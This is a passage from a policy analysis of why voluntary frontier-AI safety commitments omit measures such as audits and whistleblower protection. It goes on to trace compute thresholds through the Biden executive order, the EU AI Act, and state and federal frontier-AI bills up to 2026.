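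Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) together earned about 8 of the 48 points available to all sixteen companies across the commitment's three indicators.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against thieves in detail. Wang and colleagues also acknowledged that the promise about weights fits some signatories poorly, because they largely do not develop models. Nor could the researchers tell whether the commitments had changed what companies did. The scores therefore measure what outsiders can verify better than what companies did, but being hard to verify is still a serious weakness in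 a public promise. Tim Fist, a researcher at CNAS, had warned in the week of the announcement that in security there was "a big difference between doing something on paper" and doing it well enough to reduce the main risks.

These results are a good argument for legislation but don't explain the omissions well. The White House accepted a promise to protect model weights that it had no way to check, so the difficulty of checking can't be why it didn't ask companies to promise audits or fair treatment for whistleblowers. An independent audit would even have helped with the problem Wang and colleagues found, because an auditor can examine a company's security without publishing the details.

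Governments could also have made the promises more specific or easier to verify without passing a law, though only a law can compel a company that refuses to cooperate. For example, Wang and colleagues suggested that six months after signing, companies publish a report on what they had done for each commitment. They found that a later set of White House commitments, made in 2024 to combat image-based sexual abuse, already followed some of their recommendations.

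### The companies would not have signed

Any company can refuse to sign a voluntary commitment, so a government that wants all the leading developers at the same announcement can ask for no more than the most reluctant of them will accept. The White House could have gone ahead without one of the seven companies, but both sides knew that the announcement would have been much less impressive without Google or Meta.

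The New York Times took roughly this view at the time. Its report, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, described the agreed rules as "largely the lowest common denominator" and said every company could interpret them differently. Experts told the newspaper that the companies were already doing what they had promised. The report gave model security as an example, since the companies had an interest in protecting their intellectual property anyway. It also described the standards as an effort by the companies to "forestall, or shape" legislation by policing themselves.

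President Biden's account fits this description. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said the companies would implement the commitments immediately. Companies can do that with practices they already have, but they would have found it much harder to start independent audits immediately because they would first have had to find auditors and agree on a standard.

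The signatories' disagreement is clearest on the release of model weights. The July text says companies will release weights "only when intended" but gives no guidance on how to decide. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, listed this among the announcement's most notable omissions. Meta allowed people to download and modify some of its most advanced models, while most of the other companies were more reluctant to do so and some had warned of misuse. Ee and O'Brien were not surprised that the seven companies had reached no consensus. Meta might well have refused to sign a rule strict enough for the more cautious companies.

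The promise on red-teaming has a related gap. Companies agreed to test their models but did not explicitly agree to base any decision on the results. The text does not require anyone to brief senior managers before a release, and outside testers may see only an earlier version of the model. Any company could have promised more without help from the state, so the first explanation doesn't account for the gap.

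Other features of the texts also suggest bargaining. The wording became softer when eight more companies signed in September 2023. The new signatories may have bargained for the changes, or the White House may have made them itself to suit companies with different businesses. In Seoul, companies agreed to involve outsiders "as appropriate" and to explain how, "if at all", they did so. Negotiators often use such phrases when some parties will not accept a firm duty, but cautious officials and lawyers also use them when no one has objected to one.

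Too little is known about the negotiations to tell which of these happened. On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and other senior officials met company leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, according to a White House readout (2023). By 9 June, Zients was talking of commitments "that we're working on right now", in an interview that Bloomberg Law quoted. The announcement followed on 21 July. The companies evidently contributed to the text, but neither Zients nor Prabhakar named a government proposal that a company had rejected. Officials may never have asked for the stronger measures, either because they expected a refusal or because they planned to seek them from Congress.

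The British paper is a useful comparison because it needed no signatures. The UK government wrote that it had "collaborated and engaged" with researchers, companies and civil society throughout the drafting, and it showed the companies the document before publishing it. The companies could object but could not stop publication by refusing to sign. The paper goes further than the White House commitments on two of the five measures, audits and compute, which is some evidence that the need for signatures had limited the American text.

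Whistleblower protection weakens the comparison because the British menu also omits it, even though the government could have suggested it without any company's signature and a company could have adopted it as easily as an audit. Companies may have objected during the drafting. Officials may also have seen it as a matter for employment law, or not considered it.

One objection to the second explanation is that some of the companies were publicly asking for stronger rules. Altman proposed licensing to a Senate committee in May 2023, and Microsoft wanted licences both for powerful models and for the data centres that host them. It seems odd that companies willing to seek a government licence would refuse to promise an audit.

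OpenAI could consistently support a licence that every developer needed and refuse a restriction that would apply only to itself and six others, because a law also binds a company's competitors. A company also risks little by supporting a law that is unlikely to pass soon, and the New York Times reported that members of Congress were "far from agreement" on rules for AI. James Steyer, who runs the nonprofit Common Sense Media, gave a different reason for scepticism in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, saying that history suggested many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" after making voluntary pledges and supporting regulation.

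Some companies may even have wanted licensing because it would hurt their rivals. Guha and colleagues warned that industry support for regulation can reflect capture, in which companies push for standards that only a few of them can meet. They thought this danger was greatest for licensing, which they said could keep competitors out even if nobody intended it to.

Public support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of what a company would have signed. OpenAI's and Microsoft's statements also do not show what Amazon or Inflection would have accepted, and one company's refusal could have removed a clause from a text that all seven had to share.

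A 2026 executive order shows how fragile even a voluntary arrangement can be. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) described the order in the legal publication Lawfare. It covered the voluntary review of frontier models before their release and disclaimed any power to compel companies. The White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign it, but by Frazier and Rozenshtein's account, "a few last-minute calls" were enough to stop it.

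A different version followed in June. According to a paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, this order is less ambitious than the draft Trump had withdrawn, and it may not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or pre-release approval. Trump said he had not wanted to hinder American leadership in AI. The episode shows that a president may abandon even a non-binding draft, but it is poor evidence about 2023, because Biden's officials said they wanted legislation and so had less reason than Trump to exclude binding measures.

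### The ideas were unready or unwise

The third explanation is that governments may have left the measures out because nobody yet knew how to make them work, or because the measures might have done harm. This could be true whether or not the companies resisted them.

Guha and colleagues, most of them lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, made this case most thoroughly. They examined four proposals for regulating AI in the United States: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They asked whether engineers agreed on a technical method for doing what each proposal required, and whether the government had the staff and institutions to enforce it. They concluded that all four had serious problems on both counts.

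The title of Guha and colleagues' paper refers to the alignment problem, the worry that an AI system may pursue something other than what people want. They argued that regulation can go wrong in a similar way. A rule may fail to reduce the harm that prompted it, which they called vertical misalignment, or it may serve one public goal at the expense of another, which they called horizontal misalignment. For example, protecting privacy can make it harder to test a system for bias against particular groups.

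Guha and colleagues' main example of a rule that misses its target concerned biological weapons. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on a class in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible pathogens and described ways to obtain them. The study received wide press coverage while people were proposing to register, license or stop the development of large language models. Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia gave substantially similar information. They suggested that the authorities might achieve more by investigating laboratories that had not joined an industry body for companies that make DNA to order.

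Models have become far more capable since that comparison was made, so it is no longer a good guide to how much help an AI model could give. The point about laboratories does not depend on the comparison, because someone who wants to build a biological weapon still needs materials and somewhere to make it.

The feasibility problems are more general. Guha and colleagues observed that a general-purpose model has no single use for which a regulator could set a standard, unlike a car, which a regulator can test in realistic crashes. Developers also update their models often, so regulators would have to decide which changes required new approval. No federal agency was well placed to audit AI systems, and the private auditing industry was "in its infancy". Guha and colleagues also expected the government to have trouble hiring enough people who understood the technology.

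Some of these measures might also have been unwise even if feasible. Large companies can more easily afford a licence, so licensing could leave the market to a handful of them and slow useful safety research elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (November 2023) gives a short version of the same argument and estimates that the agency, standards and tests needed for licensing would take "months, if not years" to establish. Officials could have read it before the Seoul summit, but it came too late to influence the White House commitments.

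Similar doubts were already circulating by July 2023, including among supporters of regulation. Anderljung and colleagues thought government intervention would be necessary, but they set out what should be in place before governments adopted strict enforcement. Researchers would need to develop safety standards and reliable ways to test models against them, and regulators would need enough expertise of their own. The rules would need regular updates and should burden smaller developers as little as possible.

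"Frontier AI Regulation" warned that premature action could "risk ossification", meaning that rules might become fixed while the technology moved on. The paper also acknowledged that its definition of a frontier model was "lacking in sufficient precision" for use in regulation. A law needs to state which models it covers, so this was a practical obstacle to any of the five measures that would apply only to frontier developers.

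The UK government was similarly cautious, writing that some of the practices in its paper might "ultimately prove technically infeasible or undesirable". That warning was about practices the government had included, though it is often relevant to the omitted measures too. Since officials included ideas they thought might fail, uncertainty alone can't explain why they left others out.

In the other texts, too, governments and companies accepted unfinished ideas when they wanted to. The July commitments cover models more powerful than the current frontier. Guha and colleagues gave almost the same category, language models more capable than GPT-4, as an example of one that is hard to define precisely. In Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk, although the British government had said six months earlier that no set of tests was likely to detect all such risks reliably.

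Watermarking fits the third explanation better. Guha and colleagues described the ability to mark AI-generated material reliably as heavily disputed, particularly for text, and the White House commitments cover sound and images but not text. Ee and O'Brien noted the technical barriers to watermarking text, but said it was unclear whether these or political barriers had led to the omission.

Defenders of the third explanation can answer that a mistake is easier to correct in a voluntary commitment than in a law. A company that chooses a bad threshold can change it and explain why, whereas a legislature may take years to amend a statute. It was therefore reasonable to try out risk thresholds as voluntary commitments and to delay licensing.

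This is a good defence of leaving out a licence but a much worse one of leaving out audits, because it implies that a voluntary text is exactly the place to try an unfinished idea. If auditing was still undeveloped, a promise by fifteen leading companies to hire auditors would have helped it develop. Despite their doubts, Guha and colleagues thought third-party audits might be effective at verifying companies' claims about their systems. They recommended an institution to oversee the auditors, like the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

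The third explanation also does little to account for the omission of whistleblower protection. Many industries already had such protection, and Anderljung and colleagues mentioned it as something regulators could establish for AI "as in other industries". Drafters might still have had to decide which concerns to cover and how to protect trade secrets, but they would not have had to wait for a new scientific method.

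The four proposals that Guha and colleagues examine include only two of the five measures, licensing and auditing. They also deliberately set aside political feasibility, meaning what Congress or regulators could get past their opponents. Their article shows that officials had respectable reasons for caution, but not that those reasons influenced anyone in the negotiations.

They still thought governments should act, and recommended a system for reporting harmful AI incidents, which would give officials information that only companies had so far. They also worried that disagreement over details would lead Congress to repeat its record on privacy and online platforms, on which it had passed no comprehensive law in a decade.

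### Evidence that would decide between them

The best evidence would be the successive drafts of each text, with the companies' comments on them. If an early White House draft had included a promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers, and the next draft had dropped it after a company objected, that would support the second explanation for that measure more strongly than anything now public. If a company's objection gave a reason, such as the lack of an auditing standard, it would also lend some support to the third explanation.

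Internal government papers would matter as much as drafts, which cannot show why officials never proposed something. A memo reserving liability for Congress would support the first explanation. A memo advising officials not to ask for audits, because the companies would walk out, would support the second, even if no company had said so. For the British paper, the version the government showed to companies would be especially valuable, since readers could compare it line by line with the published one.

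The public may learn even less about more recent negotiations than about those in 2023, when it could at least read the final text. In August 2026, companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington to review a draft voluntary framework for vetting frontier models. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

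Without such records, three questions can be put to each measure in turn:

1. Could one company have carried it out by its own promise?
2. Did companies resist it once a government proposed to make it binding?
3. Could someone have defined it in 2023, and has later law defined it?

Some measures, such as licensing, need a state, so they could not have been in a voluntary text, whatever the companies wanted. Others work better with a state's involvement, but a company could adopt them alone, so the need for legislation is not enough to explain their omission. Some measures fall in between, because a company could adopt them alone but would lose business to competitors that did not.

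The negotiating records are missing, so answering the second question means looking at how companies behaved later. Bills name specific duties and penalties, so companies have to take more definite positions on them than on regulation in general, as in the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047. But a company may oppose a whole bill because of one clause, or prefer a federal law to a state one, and it might have accepted a voluntary version of a measure it fought as a legal duty. Resistance is most informative when a company objected to the particular measure and had little else in the bill to object to. If companies accepted a measure without much of a fight, the second explanation is less plausible for that measure, though their views may have changed since 2023.

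The third question has two parts because a measure can become definable over time. A definition has to be precise enough for a company to know whether it has complied. If lawmakers later wrote one using ideas that researchers had already published in 2023, the measure could probably have been defined then. If they had to wait for new tests, or passed a law that left the definition to someone else, the doubts raised in 2023 look better founded. A measure can be well defined and still be unwise, so evidence about how a law has worked in practice also matters.

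The answers are more informative together than separately. If companies could have promised a measure but later fought it, and lawmakers defined it without much trouble, the companies probably would not have signed it. If companies could have promised a measure and did not fight it later, but nobody has managed to define it, unreadiness is the better explanation. The hardest case to explain is a measure that companies could have promised and hardly resisted, and that lawmakers easily defined. None of the three explanations fits it well, and the most likely reason for its absence is that nobody in the negotiations asked for it.

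## Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is the simplest of the five measures to draft, since it needs only a number and a rule about which operations count towards it. The voluntary commitments did not include one. In October 2023, three months after announcing the first commitments, the Biden White House set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in an executive order. The main American bills on frontier AI have used that figure since.

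### The case for a number

Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers and regulators to know before training began whether the rules would apply to a model. One simple option was to treat any broadly trained model as possibly dangerous if its training used more than a set amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, because models trained with more compute tended to have broader and stronger abilities.

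A compute threshold is simple and objective. Compute for a large training run is expensive, so developers plan it carefully and know roughly where a model will fall before they start. At 2023 prices, 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost nearly $100 million or more in computing alone, and a company that can spend that much can afford to comply with some regulation. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a blanket exemption for models below the threshold, so that academics and small companies could be sure the rules did not apply to them.

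The researchers also saw that a fixed threshold would become outdated. As algorithms improve, developers get more capability from the same number of operations, so models below the threshold become more likely to be dangerous. The threshold could therefore fall over time by a formula tied to new models' scores on standard tests, much as American law adjusts dollar amounts for inflation. Another developer could also further train an openly released model that was just below the threshold. To address this, the researchers proposed some minimal rules for openly releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute.

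Heim and Koessler added in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that outsiders can check compute without learning a developer's secrets. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, even if it never sees the model or its data. One Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training at the time of GPT-4, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, reaching 10²⁶ operations would take 53,000 A100s about ten weeks, which would be hard to hide from the data centre's owner. In practice it would take longer because chips rarely run at full speed.

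### A worked example

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024 after training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training compute was

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta trained one of the strongest models that anyone could download in 2024 using almost four times the compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act (10²⁵ floating-point operations), but less than two-fifths of the American threshold (10²⁶). To cross the American threshold with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens.

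The rule of thumb covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model, for example by training it on good answers. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute and, except for one small robotics model, at most about 14%. An extra 14% would not move Llama 3.1 across either threshold, but it would take a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training just over 10²⁶. The rule about what compute to count can therefore determine whether a model near a threshold crosses it.

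### What a company could have promised

Anthropic began using compute to trigger its own precautions two months after the first White House announcement. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to testing a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during training. Effective compute is raw compute adjusted for better algorithms, so the policy partly addressed the problem of thresholds becoming outdated. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, released that December, set its trigger at every twofold increase.

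Both companies measured growth from their own earlier models rather than setting one figure for the industry, and each decided how to respond to the results. A shared figure would have been no harder to adopt. The White House could have asked companies to red-team every model above a certain amount of compute, which would have cleared up the confusion over what "current industry frontier" meant in the July text. This would have added little work, since the companies were already promising to red-team new models.

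Disclosure was a more likely obstacle. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training compute, citing both competition and safety. Other developers were also becoming more secretive. A company that publicly reports crossing a threshold reveals something about its methods and spending to its rivals. Companies could still have reported the figure to the government in confidence, as the British menu suggested.

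### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Until the Commerce Department wrote a fuller definition, the order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Companies had to tell the government about current and planned training runs, describe how they protected the model weights and share the results of red-teaming. This was close to the registration of training runs that many researchers had wanted, although companies did not need permission to proceed.

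No released model was known to have crossed the threshold. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) described the order as covering systems "more advanced than any that exist today".

The order also applied to hardware. Owners had to report any cluster of machines in one data centre that had fast enough connections and a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days, so the government would have known who could train a covered model as well as who intended to.

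President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the federal threshold lasted less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but had not finalized it.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

Many developers rent their computing power, so a government could also learn about large training runs from the companies that rent it out. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that compute providers check who their largest customers are, as banks must do to prevent money laundering. Heim and other colleagues later described wider duties. As *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises them, providers could secure the computing power, keep records, verify what customers report and help enforce the rules.

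The Biden order adopted part of this idea. It required the Commerce Department to propose a rule under which American cloud companies would identify foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department published its proposal in January 2024 but did not finish the rule before Biden left office.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the seven original White House signatories, ran the world's largest cloud services and could have promised customer checks themselves. But each would have risked losing customers to suppliers with fewer checks, and the checks would have done little about developers with their own data centres. Customer checks therefore depend on the state more than a company's threshold for testing its own models does.

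They are also much easier to apply when a model is being trained than when it is being used. A large training run involves an identifiable customer who rents many chips for weeks. Finished models receive vast numbers of small requests, often automated, and Ansari points out that monitoring these raises sharper privacy problems. A provider could therefore identify every customer who trained a frontier model but still know very little about who was using one.

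### The EU AI Act

The European threshold has lasted longer than the American one. The AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train such a model, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the whole EU. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

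Because the threshold creates only a presumption, a developer can argue that a model above it is not dangerous. The Commission can also designate a model below it on other evidence, such as its test scores or number of users. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note from the law firm Fenwick, gives the example of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and might obtain nearly the same abilities with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission could still classify the small model based on what it can do.

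### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California nearly enacted a compute threshold law in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing, along with some expensive modifications of those models. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers, and it included clauses on audits, whistleblowers and liability.

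The $100 million test protected smaller developers, but it would have exempted larger training runs as computing got cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that, for chips used in machine learning, the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $100 million in mid-2023 would cost about a third as much by the end of 2026. A developer could then have used well over 10²⁶ operations to train a model without meeting the bill's cost test.

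OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic obtained amendments and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

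Newsom criticised the threshold in his veto message, arguing that a bill covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings. An expert group he convened after the veto was less critical of thresholds, and in June 2025 it advised lawmakers to combine compute with other measures.

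Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. The law took effect in January 2026. Every developer above that threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. SB 53 does not include a cost test or require customer checks.

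New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, a bill with the same compute figure, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois then passed a third law, SB 315. All three had been enacted by October 2026, when the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compared them in *Regulating the Frontier*.

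### Federal moves to override the states

Some members of Congress have tried to block state laws like these before agreeing on anything to replace them. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them.

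An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The next attempts to override state laws offered federal rules in exchange. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would override some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft targeted laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The three state laws on frontier developers could have been among them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

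Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, with other members of both parties on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of those the bill is meant to displace. The bill would bar states from imposing their own requirements on frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but would preserve states' general laws and their rules on how people use AI. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Representative Scott Peters said the bill would provide uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

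LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The state laws remain valid unless Congress passes such a bill or a court strikes them down.

| Measure | Compute line | Further test of cost or size | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | In force |
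| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue and spending on AI, for the heavier duties | Pending in the House |

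### Why the voluntary texts had no figure

This history makes it unlikely that companies kept a compute threshold out of the voluntary texts by refusing to sign one. Large companies fought SB 1047, but they had many other objections to that bill, including legal liability. SB 53 kept the compute figure but dropped or softened several of the other clauses. It met much less opposition, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. If the number had been the main problem, opponents should have fought both bills equally hard. Newsom also signed SB 53 with the threshold he had criticised a year earlier, which points the same way.

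Compute thresholds were also developed enough to use. Anderljung and colleagues published the figure in July 2023, the White House adopted it in October, and legislators have repeated it with little change. The number may be wrong, but a company can tell from its own records whether it has crossed the threshold.

None of the three explanations accounts for the omission very well. A plausible reason is that nobody needed a threshold yet. Precise scope matters most when a company might face a penalty and wants to argue that a rule does not apply to it. The July commitments carried no penalty, and the seven companies making them were known by name. A threshold would still have made the promises clearer, but officials could reasonably have thought it more useful in the executive order, which legally required companies to report.

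### Whether compute identifies dangerous models

Sara Hooker, a co-author of Anderljung's 2023 paper, became the best-known critic of compute thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she called the existing ones "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over a larger or smaller number. The thresholds also did not cover nearly all the models people were using, although some known harms, such as toxic output and leaks of private data, were present in much smaller models.

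Hooker objected mainly that the link between compute and ability was unstable. Better data and training methods let small models overtake large ones. For example, Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

This comparison looks more dramatic than it is because it uses parameters rather than compute. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. By the rule of thumb, Falcon took about five times as much compute, although it had more than twenty times as many parameters. Both were trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The example shows that compute is a poor way to rank models from different developers and years, but it does not show that a small model could match the best of its time.

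Supporters of compute thresholds focus on the leading models. The news site Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* acknowledged that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, but observed that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. If new dangers appear first in the leading models, a threshold can be used to detect them early. It will be less useful later, when other developers can reproduce the same abilities with less compute.

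Heim and Koessler agreed with much of Hooker's diagnosis but thought the objection rested on a misunderstanding of what thresholds were for. More compute tends to make a model better at predicting text, which tends to make it more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. Each link is imperfect, so compute is only a "very crude proxy for risk". They argued that regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine, and closer tests of those models to decide what their developers must do.

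Regulators in other fields already use thresholds to decide which cases need further study or extra rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a fuller study only if it does. The EU gives extra duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, without claiming that platforms become dangerous at exactly that size.

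This reply is strong where developers that cross the threshold only have to report and test, because a developer wrongly included loses little. Existing laws mostly require no more than that. Dean Ball, a policy writer sceptical of AI regulation, drew a similar distinction in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He thought the Biden order's threshold was "a plausible first draft" for getting a few large companies to talk to the government, but a poor basis for rules that imposed real costs.

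The case for using a compute threshold as a first filter is weaker when the threshold misses a dangerous model, because nobody then tests that model more closely. A lower threshold would miss fewer dangerous models but include more harmless ones, and growth in computing increases the number of harmless ones each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, while cheaper computing and a growing number of covered developers are reasons to raise it.

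Hooker proposed a threshold that would adjust automatically to cover a fixed top percentage of each year's models, along with an index that combined compute with other measures. The moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but developers could not know before training whether a model would be covered, because that would depend on what everyone else released. It would also exempt a dangerous model once enough stronger ones existed. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a formula tied to what models could do at a given level of compute. This would avoid the second problem, but someone would have to choose the capability tests.

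### Compute spent after training

None of the thresholds in the EU AI Act or the American laws counts inference compute, the computing power a model uses to produce answers, when customers use a finished model. This became a problem in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they usually do better if they can work for longer.

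*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) estimates how far inference compute can substitute for pre-training compute. Earlier research suggested that using ten times as much compute on a task often helped as much as using three to ten times as much in pre-training. Ord's rough formula counts each tenfold increase in inference compute as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. By this formula, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times its usual inference compute would gain the equivalent of 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 tenfold increases in pre-training. It would perform about as well as a model trained with 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP, although its training used a hundredth of the American threshold.

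The formula does not hold for every task. Extra inference compute helps most with problems that take people a long time or have checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. Many methods also plateau, after which more compute adds nothing. Most of a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute would have been wasted on an ordinary 2023 model. But developers have since trained models to use far more inference compute, so the plateaus now offer less protection.

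DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, is a real example of this gap. Its base model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. R1 was still comparable with o1 on several mathematics and programming tests at release.

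Reasoning is one of several ways around a threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Pistillo and Villalobos, also discusses fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and "model expansion", in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again. Expansion can reduce the compute needed by 20% to 76%. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested halving the threshold for developers who use it. This is workable because developers know which method they used and can report it.

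Inference compute is much harder to include in a threshold. Ord pointed out that existing thresholds are meant to regulate dangerous objects, while an inference threshold would depend on how someone used the object. The same model might be harmless when answering a quick question and dangerous after a week's work on one problem. Ord considered a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but thought it would make the rule more complicated and less clear-cut.

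Another proposal, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), is to count all the compute used to develop and run a model, and to have cloud companies watch for unusually heavy use. But *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous* (2025) argues that the totals would be unreliable because different people may run the same system without knowing about one another, and one system may reuse results that another used a lot of compute to produce. A developer can also train a model to reach in one step an answer that once needed a long search, which removes most of the inference compute.

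That last case is less of a loophole if the law defines training compute broadly enough. The preamble to the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data (training material generated by another model). SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, since the rest was usually small and hard to measure for every version of a model. That advice is much less attractive now that reasoning models give developers good reason to use a lot of compute in the later stages.

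Ansari concluded in 2026 that training thresholds remain a useful first screen but cannot govern what happens after training, which is a narrower version of the first-filter argument. Heim and Koessler had expected any weakening of the link between training compute and risk to be gradual, and o1 appeared only a few months after they wrote.

### Regulating large companies instead

Another response is to regulate developers by size. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that the strictest rules apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI research, whichever models they produce. A company's security, internal testing and treatment of staff affect all its models, including those it never releases. A spending test would also avoid arguments about whether compute used for a model's reasoning or fine-tuning should count toward a threshold, and companies already keep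 the necessary accounts.

American lawmakers have so far kept compute thresholds when adding tests of company size. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June 2026 draft differed from the state laws by requiring a minimum revenue for a company to count as a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act dropped that condition. Under the act, any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report when it releases the model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.

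Larger developers would have heavier duties. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, would also have to register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework and have its compliance audited. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent over the same period, would also face continuing outside assessment. The register would list companies, so it would provide less information about individual training runs than the notices required by the Biden order.

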